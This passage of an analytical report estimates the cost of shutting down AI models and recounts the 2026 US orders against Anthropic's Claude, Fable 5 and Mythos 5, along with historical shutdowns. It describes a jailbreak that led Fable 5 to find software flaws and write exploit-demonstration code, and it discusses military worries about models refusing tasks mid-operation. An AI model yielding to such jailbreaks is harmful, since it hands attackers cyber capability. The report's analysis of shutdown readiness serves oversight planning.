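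Large outages probably cause more harm than a short, announced pause of a single model would, but likely less, perhaps far less, than stopping all advanced AI for months.

### What people changed afterwards

The suppliers made or promised changes after these failures. CrowdStrike promised to release its attack files in stages and give customers more control over when they receive them. AWS turned off the faulty directory automation worldwide until it could fix the problem. OpenAI said it would extend its backup arrangements across more regions and test them more often, though The Next Web's *OpenAI hit by another outage as ChatGPT, Codex, and APIs stumble together* (2026) reported another disruption two days after the 23 July outage.

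There is much less evidence that customers diversified. Few seem to have left CrowdStrike, which told investors that it kept about 97% of its subscription revenue from existing customers in the quarter after the outage, a fall of less than half a percentage point. Unexpired contracts and CrowdStrike's discounts may explain some of this retention. The figure does not show how many customers stayed but added a second product or a manual fallback. After the AWS failure, InfoQ (2025) described a debate among engineers about spreading systems over several regions or leaving the public cloud, but this does not show how many companies did either.

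Ookla's research director told Gioino that he has seen a cycle in banking. A bank introduces something new and spends less on resilience, outages increase, customers complain, and the bank invests until outages fall again. If the same pattern holds elsewhere, outages change behaviour, but only temporarily.

If outages are the only concern, doing little may also be a reasonable response. If a service fails for fifteen hours a year, or about 0.17% of the time, and a full backup costs 1% of the service's annual value, the backup pays for itself only if an hour of failure costs about six times what an hour of normal service is worth. That may be true of an emergency department but is unlikely to be true of most offices.

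Even backups that pay for themselves often would not help in a shutdown. A hospital that runs the same AI model in two data centres is prepared for a fire in one of them, but it would lose both copies if the provider withdrew the model.

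## How can reliance on AI and the cost of a shutdown be estimated?

The cost of shutting down an AI model depends mainly on how much people lose each day without it and how many days pass before a substitute works. User counts and total spending don't measure either of these. Losing spellcheckers would be only a nuisance, even though almost everyone who types uses one. An AI that dispatches ambulances for one city has few users and a modest price, but people could die within an hour of a shutdown.

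### How widely people use AI

The US Census Bureau asks businesses every two weeks whether they have used AI. According to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, 24.6% had done so in late September and early October 2026, up from 17.3% in November 2025. In health care, the share was 27.6%. Willison's *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (2026) calculates from the same survey that 40.7% of firms with 250 or more employees use AI, compared with 23.3% of those with one to four. The share of firms using AI therefore understates the share of people who work at one. A Census working paper, *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, reports that 18% of firms used AI last winter, or 32% when weighted by employment.

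Other counts are higher. *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (FRED Blog, 2026) reports that more than half of businesses paid for AI in September, but the figure covers only customers of one payments company, Ramp. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia and found that 69% of firms were using AI. *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports that 45.2% used it for work in May, while *Polls show how AI is changing the workplace* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that 28% of employees use AI at least weekly. OpenAI alone reports more than 900 million weekly users worldwide, according to *AI Platform Outages Surge as Adoption Grows* (ICT Business), but that figure includes people using ChatGPT at home.

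Small changes in survey wording can substantially affect these numbers. In November 2025, the Census Bureau stopped asking about AI in "producing goods or services" and began asking about its use in any business function. The measured share of businesses using AI jumped from about 10% to about 18% (Tabarrok, 2026, *AI and Employment*). Because of an executive order, the Bureau has asked about "Super Intelligence" instead of AI since 19 October 2026, and this change may disrupt the series again.

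Hours of AI use are more informative about reliance than the number of users. Nordqvist reports a tracker's estimate that generative AI accounts for 6.3% of US work hours and saves 2.2% of them. The executives in Yotzov's survey used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week, and nine in ten saw no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over three years. In a Census supplement that Tabarrok discusses, 95.7% of businesses said AI had not changed their headcount in the previous six months. Most of the people who used to do the work are therefore probably still there and could take it back. However, the Census survey ended in February 2026, and AI use has grown considerably since.

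Averages also don't show who would lose most from a shutdown. Platformer describes a survey of 5,000 white-collar workers in which 40% said they would be fine never using AI again, while more than 40% of executives said it saved them over eight hours a week.

### Natural experiments

In a natural experiment, an outside event takes AI away from one group of people but not another, and researchers compare the two. The best-known case is Italy, where the data protection authority blocked ChatGPT on 1 April 2023 over privacy concerns and lifted the block in late April. ChatGPT was only four months old at the time, so few people could have reorganised their work around it.

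Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, compared over 8,000 users of GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, in Italy, Austria and France. Among developers who listed an employer or other organisation, about 2.4% published a release (a version of a program that others can download) on an average day. Italy's ban on ChatGPT lowered that share by 1.2 percentage points for Italian developers in the first two business days, after which it recovered. Kreitmeir and Raschky announced this as a fall of about 50% in Italian developers' output, but the total activity of these developers did not change significantly.

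Kreitmeir and Raschky have since replaced that paper with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), which covers more than 36,000 GitHub users, adds Spain to the comparison, and finds that the ban had no significant overall effect on output. Experienced developers resolved slightly fewer reported problems. Less experienced ones became about 10% more likely to produce something in the first two business days, perhaps because ChatGPT had been giving them wrong answers that they were slow to notice. But *Beyond Code* (2025), another study of GitHub users during a ChatGPT ban, found that beginners' productivity fell by 15.2% and had not fully recovered four weeks after the ban ended, while more experienced developers were unaffected. Because the studies disagree even about whether beginners became more or less productive, neither is a good basis for predicting the effects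 of a shutdown.

*Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, by Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, compares financial analysts in Italy with foreign analysts who covered the same Italian companies, which rules out news about the companies as an explanation. Those in Italy issued fewer forecasts. The gap between buying and selling prices for Italian shares also widened, especially for companies that few analysts followed, which suggests that investors had less information. According to a summary by WashU, where one of the researchers works, the study also shows harm to firms' productivity.

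The results of these studies are now mainly of historical interest. They all measured the effects of losing one early chatbot for a month, while Claude, Google's Bard and the coding assistant GitHub Copilot remained available in Italy. Many people also seem to have evaded the block with software that hid their location.

Recent outages offer a better test, because people use AI more and cannot evade a provider's failure. Wu (2026), in *AIDA*, assembled a registry of 5,868 outages at 30 AI and technology providers in 2025 and 2026. He then examined automated traders on Ethereum, a public blockchain that records both their trades and their release of new trading programs. After an eight-hour outage at Anthropic or OpenAI, the number of accounts releasing a new program changed as follows:

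| Day | Accounts releasing a program, as a share of normal |
|---|---|
| Day of the outage | 67% |
| 1 day later | 82% |
| 2 days later | 66% |
| 3 days later | 123% |

Total releases over the four days were about 15% below normal, a shortfall of roughly 0.6 of a normal day's releases. The eight-hour outage thus set this work back by more than eight hours, even after some catching up. The estimate is imprecise, with a plausible range from almost no loss to about 31%. Trading programs that were already running showed no detectable slowdown. These traders needed AI to write their software, and data on trades alone would not have revealed that.

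Activity can fall during an AI outage without an equal loss to society. *ESG Beliefs of Large Language Models* (2026) summarises research by Cheng, Lin and Zhao, who found that share trading drops markedly when ChatGPT is down, but a few hours of lower trading may harm nobody. In software, *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* links the newest AI tools to a 180% rise in commits (saved changes to code) but only a 30% rise in releases. Counting the commits missing during an outage would therefore greatly overstate the missing software.

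Researchers can also ask people to stop using AI, but the most dependent tend to refuse. In *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) persuaded ten frequent users in South Korea to give up chatbots for four working days. The participants worked more slowly, accepted lower standards and put tasks off until the study was over. Some asked other people for help and found them more useful than the chatbot. One student said a coding assignment that week would have kept her from taking part. METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, had the same problem in an experiment on AI coding tools. So many developers declined to work without AI that METR considered the results unreliable.

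### Asking what people would accept to give AI up

Economists can estimate the value of a free service by asking how much money people would want in exchange for giving it up. In March 2026, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues offered about 1,900 American users a hypothetical sum, chosen at random between $1 and $500, to give up all AI chatbots for a month (*What is Generative AI Worth?*, 2026). From the share who accepted each offer, they estimated an average value of $124.50 per user per month. Across 115 million users, that comes to $172 billion a year, or roughly half a per cent of US output. A July update from the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* raised the total to $183 billion. The increase came from new users, since the average value per user had fallen slightly.

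The median user would give up chatbots for a month for about $11. The average is higher because a minority value them greatly, and 12% refused even $500. Brynjolfsson and colleagues capped values at $500, so their average is too low. They also warn that people may want more than twelve times the monthly sum to go without AI for a year.

This method covers the loss of all chatbots at once, which no outage has yet tested. But each person answers as if everyone else would keep theirs. Part of what they value may be keeping up with colleagues, and that part would disappear if everybody stopped. On the other hand, respondents are unlikely to include what they would lose if their bank or hospital lost its AI on the same day. A survey of chatbot users would also miss patients who have never used a chatbot but whose scans are read by an AI.

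### Removing AI from a model of the economy

An input-output table records what each industry buys from every other. To estimate an industry's importance, economists can delete it from the table and recalculate total output. This calculation usually counts the orders that suppliers lose. If AI companies vanished, they would stop buying electricity and computer chips, and the sellers would cut their own purchases. The calculation leaves out losses to AI's users, such as a hospital that could no longer read its scans. Official tables also do not yet list AI as a separate industry, so a researcher has to guess how much of "computing services" to delete.

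To include the users' loss, the model must specify how industries produce without AI. The simplest assumption is that each industry needs its inputs in fixed proportions, as a car needs four wheels. An industry that loses 90% of its AI then loses 90% of its output, even if AI was only 2% of its costs, and its customers lose output too. For a given set of links between industries, this assumption gives an upper bound on lost production, because it means nobody can replace the lost AI with a person, an older program or a rival AI system.

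A more flexible formula lets them substitute:

output = [(1 − a) + a × q^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Here output is expressed as a share of its normal level, a is AI's share of costs, and q is the share of AI that remains. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily other inputs can replace AI. With a at 2% and q at 10%, output varies greatly with σ.

| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | Fall in output |
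|---|---|
| 0 (fixed proportions) | 90% |
| 0.5 | 15% |
| 1 | 4.5% |
| 2 | 2.7% |

Nobody has a reliable value of σ for AI. Economists who forecast what losing Russian gas would cost Germany in 2022 disagreed largely about the same kind of number. The value of σ also rises with time. An ambulance service that loses its dispatch software has almost no alternative for the first ten minutes, so fixed proportions may describe it well then. After a year it will have hired dispatchers, and fixed proportions will no longer describe it.

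### Borrowing figures from power cuts and satellite navigation

Electricity planners use the value of lost load, the cost to customers of each unit of electricity not delivered. They estimate it from surveys, lost production, or what customers spend on backup generators. The research institute RTI International estimated in 2019 that losing GPS would cost the United States about $1 billion a day, and about 50% more in the planting season, when farmers use it to steer their tractors.

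An analyst could borrow such a figure by treating AI as similarly important, but the comparison with electricity is poor. Almost nothing works without power, whereas most office work continues without a chatbot. AI also has no natural unit, since the same amount of computing may produce a short poem or a cancer diagnosis. GPS is a closer match. Many systems rely on it without their users noticing, such as telephone networks that take the time from its satellites, and the United States switched off its older radio navigation system, Loran-C, in 2010. Even so, a borrowed figure can only show what order of magnitude is conceivable. The most useful part of this approach is probably its attention to what customers pay for backup, because a firm's spending on a second AI supplier or a night shift shows how much it fears losing the AI it uses.

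### A worked estimate

Suppose 40% of workers use AI and it saves them 5% of their time. If all AI stops, the economy loses about 0.40 × 0.05 = 2% of its effective labour. Workers receive about 60% of national income in many rich countries, and economists usually use this share to estimate that a 1% fall in labour reduces output by about 0.6%. Output therefore falls by about 0.02 × 0.6 = 1.2%. Nordqvist reports US figures very close to these assumptions. A saving of 2.2% of all work hours gives a fall in output of 1.3%.

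This loss would be comparable to a mild recession. The estimate may be too high, since Wu cites a study of customer-support agents who had used an AI assistant for several months and kept their faster pace when it went down, because they had learned from it. The estimate may also be too low, because it assumes that every task remains possible without AI and only takes longer.

Now add one service for which that is false. Suppose banks use an AI to screen card payments for fraud and have scrapped the older system, so that card payments stop until they rebuild it two weeks later. Suppose also that this halts a tenth of the economy. In a country that produces $1 trillion a year, the losses would be roughly these:

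| Length of shutdown | Slower work | Card payments | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | $33 million | $270 million | $300 million |
| 2 weeks | $460 million | $3.8 billion | $4.3 billion |
| 1 year | $12 billion | $3.8 billion | $16 billion |

In the first two weeks, the payments failure costs about eight times as much as all the slower work combined, although the banks may spend very little on the AI and only a few hundred people may operate it. Counting users would not have revealed how large this loss is. If the rebuild took two months, the payments loss would exceed $16 billion. With a tested fallback that worked within a day, it would be about $270 million.

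Output also leaves out most harm to people. US regulators value preventing one death at more than $10 million. If the shutdown led to 1,000 extra deaths in hospitals, the loss by that measure would be about as large as the output lost in a year of slower work, but it would hardly appear in the national accounts.

### How the cost changes with time

The daily loss rarely stays constant, as the hospital's growing backlog of scans shows. The table above assumes that slower work costs $33 million every day of the year, which is reasonable if all AI is off and nothing else saves as much time. If only one provider has stopped, its users can move to rivals. If they move quickly enough to halve the daily loss every week, slower work would cost about $330 million over the year instead of $12 billion, even if everyone had used that provider. Nearly all of that loss would fall in the first month or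 so.

Evidence from 2026 suggests that most ordinary office use of AI could stop for weeks without serious harm. The large uncertainty is about a small number of services like the payment screen, and nobody has a complete list of them.

### Who holds the missing data

AI providers know the most about use because their logs record which customers send which kinds of task, and how demand jumps when a competitor fails. But the providers publish little that would help estimate reliance. Wu found that 95% of the status reports from AI companies omit the cause of the outage, and public records do not show which of the traders he studied subscribed to which provider or switched to another. Cloud companies and payment firms such as Ramp can see who buys from two AI suppliers at once.

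Only a hospital knows whether it still has someone who can read a scan at night, and AI providers cannot tell from their logs. Even the hospital may not know how long it could run on paper procedures unless it has tried, or that its laboratory's software contains an AI model. Insurers, regulators and statistical offices could ask for this information. The Census Bureau already asks hundreds of thousands of businesses whether they used AI in the past two weeks. Planners would learn much more about the cost of a shutdown if it also asked how long those businesses could operate without AI.

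## What happened when the US government ordered AI models out of use in 2026?

In 2026 the US government twice ordered models made by Anthropic out of use. The first order, in February, followed a dispute over what the military could do with Claude, Anthropic's family of models. The second, in June, came from a fear that outsiders could get past a new model's safeguards and use it for cyberattacks. Neither order arose from misalignment, but both resemble a shutdown more closely than an outage does, because officials chose to give up models that were working normally.

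### The dispute over Claude at the Pentagon

In late 2024, Claude became the first frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time) on the Pentagon's classified networks. Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* says it worked there much like a chatbot. It turned large amounts of unsorted information into readable summaries and had no connection to anything that could fire a weapon. But according to Capital Brief, Claude was part of Maven, a system built by the defence software company Palantir that helped choose and rank targets in the US campaign in Iran. Pentagon programmers also wrote software with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool.

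Anthropic's terms ruled out using its models for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, but the Pentagon wanted to use them for any lawful purpose. A senior official argued in Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) that the boundaries of both exceptions were unclear, and that the military could not negotiate each use with a supplier or have Claude unexpectedly block one. Ma's *Trump orders U.S. government to stop using Anthropic* (2026) reports that the Pentagon also said it had no intention of conducting mass surveillance or removing humans from targeting decisions. Anthropic maintained that AI is not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that domestic surveillance violates fundamental rights.

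On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but allowed six months for agencies such as the Pentagon. The same day, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label the government normally reserves for firms linked to foreign adversaries. *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as ‘supply chain risk’* (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026) reports that the Pentagon made the designation formal in early March. The designation required military contractors to stop using Claude in their work for the Pentagon as well.

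The six months show that the Pentagon depended on Claude. Two weeks before the order, the official who spoke to Axios had conceded that cutting Anthropic off would require "an orderly replacement". The government then called the company a national security risk while using its model in a war. It could do both with some consistency because the danger it alleged was that Claude might refuse a task or stop at a bad moment. If officials had believed that Claude was corrupting the target lists, the decision whether to keep using it would have been much harder, and the case does not show what they would have done.

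### Seven months to replace one model

Replacing what people had built around Claude took longer than replacing the model itself. A source close to Palantir told Scientific American that installing a different model was simple, and according to the magazine the swap takes minutes. But in Maven, for example, Palantir had used Claude Code to build prompts and workflows, and it had to rebuild parts of the software.

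Many of the people who had to carry out the order disliked it, according to Reuters interviews with Pentagon staff, former officials and contractors published in Air Force Times. Some staff were "slow-rolling" the change because they were still using Claude to automate their work. Developers did not want to lose the agents they had built to search large amounts of data, and people went back to doing some of that searching in Microsoft Excel. One official called the change wasteful but said staff complied because nobody wanted to end a career over it. Another agreed that losing Claude Code had frustrated developers, but said they should not have relied on a single tool.

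Staff also had reason to think the ban might not last. The chief information officer of one federal agency planned to delay, betting that the two sides would settle before the deadline. Contractors had to decide whether to commit to a rival or keep an easy way back to Claude.

The uncertainty lasted for months. In late August a federal judge in San Francisco, Rita Lin, struck down one of two parallel designations as unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's views, and blocked Trump's government-wide ban. *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that her ruling left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier. On 2 September Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the company was "back on the right side". The next day Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, replied that it was still a supply-chain risk, according to *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist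 despite Lutnick comments* (Curi, 2026).

On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing military operations to fail. In October, 17 former national security officials asked the full court to rehear the case. *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision* (Vincent, 2026) reports that they called the designation a pretext.

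The majority's concern applies to any army that relies on an AI model. The supplier's ability to switch off the model becomes a military risk, even if that ability exists to protect people from a misaligned AI. The army may then insist on a model that its maker cannot switch off.

Forecasts of how long the removal would take varied widely. Hegseth promised a seamless transition within six months. On 17 March the Pentagon's chief AI officer said it would take more than a month just to start moving away from the Anthropic products in use in Iran, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). Joe Saunders, who runs the contractor RunSafe Security, told Reuters that certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months.

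The result was much closer to the Pentagon's forecast than to Saunders's. On 10 September Michael said that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other models, that Maven had moved "months ago", and that the rest would follow by the end of the month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). On that schedule the removal would take about seven months, one more than Trump had allowed.

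The Pentagon probably beat the longer forecast partly because replacements were available early. Elon Musk's xAI had already agreed to classified work when the February order came, and OpenAI announced an agreement within hours of the blacklisting. The Pentagon also hurried the move, and Saunders was describing how long certification could take rather than a typical case. But the 90% figure comes from the official who led the negotiations with Anthropic, and he had a strong incentive to describe the exit as smooth.

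Moving the work to another model also did not guarantee that staff could do as much as before. Michael said that Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT better than Claude and found xAI's Grok faster. In March a contractor had told Reuters that Claude was the best and that Grok often gave inconsistent answers. Both accounts are anecdotes, and the models had changed between the two. Another official told Vincent that 20 minutes' work at home with Claude took four hours on government systems. The official was describing the Pentagon's unclassified AI portal and complained of being unable to build agents there, so the difference is weak evidence of the effect of losing Claude.

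Michael called the Pentagon's reliance on one model a mistake because any supplier might fall behind, a concern that applies regardless of who was right in the dispute.

### Fable 5 and Mythos 5 go offline

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to selected partners for defending computer systems.

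Two days later Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told officials that its researchers had found a jailbreak (a way past the model's safeguards) for Fable 5, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Fortune (2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, described the jailbreak to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and added that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every company's frontier models.

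At 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a Commerce Department directive under export control rules. It barred all foreign nationals from both models, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own employees. The company could not check nationalities in real time, so it cut off everyone. Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026) reports that the government gave it 90 minutes. At least one user kept access for longer. *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (Willison, 2026) describes a program that sent Fable 5 a message about once a minute. A message first failed at 9:59 pm, just over four and a half hours after the directive arrived.

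### The dispute over the evidence

The government said it acted because hostile users might jailbreak the models and use them in attacks. In the White House's account, summarised in the Executive Brief's *In 24 hours, White House exports controls hit Anthropic’s Fable 5*, officials had the National Security Agency review Amazon's findings and believed they had proof. They first urged Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily and work with them on a fix. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for more time and information but did not commit to withdrawing it. Bessent feared that attacks using Mythos could endanger the global financial system, and Anthropic itself says that Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than all but the most skilled people.

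Anthropic complied but disputed the grounds. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the company objected that the letter gave no details and that officials had described the evidence only verbally. It called the jailbreak narrow, meaning it unlocked one kind of behaviour rather than the model's hacking abilities in general. A source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had notified the government of the launch several times and heard no objection.

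Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published after further testing, reports that Amazon's researchers had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic says that less capable models could find the same flaws, and that all eight other models it tested, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could produce the same demonstration. Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) reports that cybersecurity experts outside Anthropic also disputed that the findings justified Amazon's alarm.

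These tests are good evidence that the demonstration itself gave attackers little they could not get elsewhere, though Anthropic had a strong interest in the result. They do not show what else the method, or a variation on it, might have made the model do. Officials could reasonably worry that a safeguard that had failed within two days would fail again in a more dangerous way. Anthropic could answer that testers had spent thousands of hours on the safeguards before the launch without finding a jailbreak that worked broadly. The government has not published the evidence that persuaded it, so outsiders cannot judge how strong its case was.

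To settle the dispute, Anthropic trained an additional classifier, a small AI that screens requests and answers. Anthropic says that the classifier blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases, and that government researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and judged both extremely strong. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group of US organisations. The group consisted of more than 100 companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on 1 July, 19 days after the directive.

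### What customers lost

Anthropic's other models stayed available throughout, including Claude Opus 4.8, the latest of its less powerful models. But software that used Fable 5 did not necessarily switch to Opus 4.8 automatically. Willison's program received an error message with an instruction to use Opus 4.8 instead. A customer whose software had no fallback would have had to change the setting by hand, which is a small job but required somebody to be available on a Friday night. Fable 5 does pass requests to Opus 4.8 when its safeguards block them, but that works only while Fable 5 is running.

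There are no reliable figures for customers' losses. *Anthropic’s Mythos-Class Fable Shutdown Raises Questions About Sovereignty and AI Continuity* (Willing, 2026) calls the episode a warning to business customers. Customers could claim refunds for Fable 5 credits until 20 June, according to the business blog Enterprise DNA. Most customers probably lost little, since they had managed with Opus 4.8 or a rival until that Tuesday. They were still worse off in one way after the models returned, because the new classifier blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming.

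### Why one stop took hours and the other months

| | Claude at the Pentagon | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Time in use before the order | More than a year | Three days |
| Notice | Six months | Hours |
| Fallback | Rival models after security approval; some manual work | Opus 4.8 or a rival model |
| Time taken to stop | About seven months | Under five hours |
| Time out of use | No planned return | 19 days |
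| Who bore the cost | The Pentagon, its contractors and Anthropic | Mainly Anthropic and its customers |

The two times measure different things, because in June Anthropic stopped the models first and left customers to find a substitute, while the Pentagon kept Claude running until substitutes were ready. The Pentagon's seven months are therefore mostly the time it needed to leave without interrupting its work. It could presumably have cut Claude off in an afternoon, but Maven would then have lost part of its software during a war.

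The deadlines may also have depended on who would bear the losses. The government allowed six months when its own operations were at stake, but only hours when the losses fell mostly on Anthropic and its customers. However, the danger in June was also supposedly more urgent, and hardly anyone had come to rely on the models, either of which could explain the shorter deadline. The slower case was also expensive for Anthropic, which says the supply-chain designation has cost it billions of dollars in business.

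If a provider found that a widely used model was misaligned, its customers might get only the few hours' notice that Fable 5's users had, despite relying on the model as deeply as the Pentagon relied on Claude. Neither case combined such deep reliance with such short notice.

In both cases, other advanced models stayed available. Pentagon staff moved to ChatGPT, Grok and Google's Gemini, and Fable 5's users could return to Opus 4.8 the same evening. A fault shared by all advanced models would leave users with no such alternative, and the evidence from June shows how this could happen. In Anthropic's own tests, Opus 4.8 could produce the same exploit demonstration that had alarmed the government. If that had been reason enough to withdraw a model, officials would have had to withdraw Opus 4.8 too, along with several competitors' models. They could reply that they were concerned about the stronger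 abilities behind Fable 5's safeguards, which Opus 4.8 lacks. If the problem had instead been a flaw in a training method that every developer uses, officials could not have made that distinction, and Pentagon staff would have had to do the work themselves with spreadsheets.

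## How have societies stopped things they relied on at short notice?

Neither of the 2026 orders cut people off within hours from an AI they had relied on for years, but governments and companies have stopped other things about as abruptly. They closed US airspace in 2001, withdrew the painkiller Vioxx in 2004, grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019 and locked down much of the world in 2020. None of these cases involved a misaligned AI, and only the 737 MAX involved automation that behaved dangerously.

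### The closure of US airspace in 2001

On the morning of 11 September 2001, about 4,500 aircraft were in the air over the United States when hijackers began crashing airliners into buildings. According to the 9/11 Commission, the FAA's regional control centre in Boston stopped departures in its area within minutes of the second crash, which happened at 9:03, and the New York centre closed its airspace. A manager at the FAA's national Command Center in Virginia then asked headquarters whether to stop departures nationwide. Executives were still discussing this at 9:25, when the Command Center gave the order itself.

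At 9:42 the Command Center learned from news reports that an aircraft had hit the Pentagon. Its national operations manager, Ben Sliney, who was on his first day in the job, ordered every aircraft to land at the nearest airport. He later told the 9/11 Commission that he believed he had the authority because he was responsible for the safe operation of the airspace. A commissioner suggested that, at one level, these decisions had not been his to make. Sliney said the decisions had neither helped nor hurt his career.

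The FAA had a plan for clearing the airspace, written with the air defence command in 1971 for a military emergency. The trade magazine AIN (2007) reports that the officials in charge probably didn't know about it, although the steps they improvised closely matched it. Improvising probably worked because controllers landed aircraft every day. Sliney said that only the scale of the nationwide halt to departures was unfamiliar.

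Sources differ on when the airspace was clear. *Shutting Down the Sky* (Dwyre, 2021), which is based on FAA records in the US National Archives, gives 12:16 pm, while AIN puts the last civilian landing at 2:07 pm. The landings therefore took between two and a half and four and a half hours. The FAA still allowed medical, military and police flights, and gave each one an identification code tied to its purpose, its route and the names of everyone on board.

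Reopening was slower because airports first had to prove that they had introduced new security measures. On 12 September the FAA let diverted airliners continue to their destinations. Ordinary passenger flights could resume at 11 am on 13 September from a list of approved airports, which grew from 52 to at least 200 within three hours, but only 250 commercial aircraft were flying at 4:30 that afternoon. The government also allowed private flights that morning, then banned them again almost at once because the FBI and CIA objected. A week after the attacks, most private pilots who navigated by sight were still grounded and Washington's Reagan National Airport was still closed. FlightGlobal reported that foreign airlines also had to meet the new security rules before they could return. According to an FAA retrospective, many employees worked 14 to 16 hours a day for the next 45 days, partly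 on plans for the reopening.

The closure itself caused only a small part of the airlines' losses. GAO, Congress's auditor, estimated in *Financial Management* (2001) that passenger airlines lost $988 million in the first four days and between $6.5 billion and $10.5 billion by the end of the year. The closure accounted for about 9% to 15% of that total, and most of the rest came from passengers who were afraid to fly. The airlines' trade association put the cost of the four-day halt higher, at $1.36 billion for the major carriers, according to Warwick. The JEC Democratic staff, who advised members of Congress on economics, estimated $815 million to $1 billion after subtracting what the airlines would have lost anyway.

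Taxpayers bore much of this loss. Eleven days after the attacks, the president signed a law offering airlines $5 billion in grants and $10 billion in loan guarantees. By 2003, the government had paid out $4.6 billion of the grants, and the major airlines had recovered about 73% of the losses they claimed, according to GAO's *Aviation Assistance* (2003). The government also began to insure airlines against war and terrorism, after the major carriers' premiums for this rose from about $12 million a year to more than $700 million. *Bailing Out Congress* (Lewinsohn, 2005) defends the law as a brief stabilisation measure that didn't seriously distort the market. But the Joint Economic Committee's Democratic staff pointed out that the package gave nothing to laid-off workers, and Continental Airlines alone planned to cut as many as 12,000 jobs.

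The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer estimated in 2006 that about 1,500 more Americans than usual died on the roads in the year after the September 11 attacks because people drove instead of flying. Most of them drove out of fear rather than because airspace was closed, but the deaths show that a fallback can have its own dangers.

### The COVID-19 lockdowns of 2020

In 2020, governments had weeks to decide whether to stop much of ordinary life. The World Health Organization declared an international emergency on 30 January and called COVID-19 a pandemic on 11 March. California issued the first statewide US lockdown order on 19 March, and nearly all other states followed within two or three weeks, according to *What drives the effectiveness of social distancing in combating COVID-19*. Authority was divided, and some counties and cities acted before their states did. Some states only gave advice,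 and a few issued no order.

Britain locked down on 23 March 2020. The UK Covid Inquiry later judged that the response of the UK's four governments was often "too little, too late" (*Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations*, 2025). It found that locking down a week earlier would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England during the first wave (Ireland, 2025, *23,000 COVID deaths could have been avoided with earlier lockdown, inquiry finds*). This figure comes from modelling, so it depends on assumptions about how people would have behaved. The inquiry also concluded that earlier, milder restrictions might have made a lockdown unnecessary (Kapoor, 2025). Because infections multiply, waiting led to more deaths and made stricter measures necessary.

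World output fell by about 3% in 2020, less than the 4.4% the IMF (2020) had projected that October. Economists disagree about how much of the fall came from government orders and how much from people's caution.

In *Fear, Lockdown, and Diversion*, Goolsbee and Syverson (2020) tried to separate the effect of lockdown orders from that of customers' fear. They used location data from about 45 million mobile phones to track visits to more than 2.25 million US businesses, which fell by about 60% between early March and mid-April. A local outbreak might both frighten customers and prompt officials to issue an order, so visits could fall when an order was issued even if the order changed nothing. Orders therefore may not have caused most of the fall, even though they appear to in a simple comparison of visits with and without an order.

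Goolsbee and Syverson therefore compared businesses within the same commuting area but on different sides of a county or state line. In the Quad Cities, for example, the towns in Illinois were under an order while their neighbours in Iowa were not. People on both sides followed much the same news and faced a similar risk of infection. Visits fell sharply on both sides, and the orders reduced them by only about 7% more.

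The paper presents this result as 7 of the 60 percentage points. But its method measures a 7% cut in the visits that would otherwise have remained, or only about 3% of the pre-pandemic level. By this measure, the orders mattered even less than the paper's summary suggests. Other patterns in the data also point to fear. Visits began falling before most orders took effect, and customers moved from crowded shops to quieter ones. Visits fell by about 8% when governments imposed orders and rose by only about 5% when they lifted them.

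The design could miss part of the orders' effect if an order in Illinois also alarmed people in Iowa. Shop visits are also an imperfect measure of output, and the data exclude factories. The study *Japan's voluntary lockdown* found that a state of emergency with no legal force reduced outings by 8.5%, about as much as binding orders reduced visits in the United States. Official announcements may therefore have worked largely by convincing people that the danger was real.

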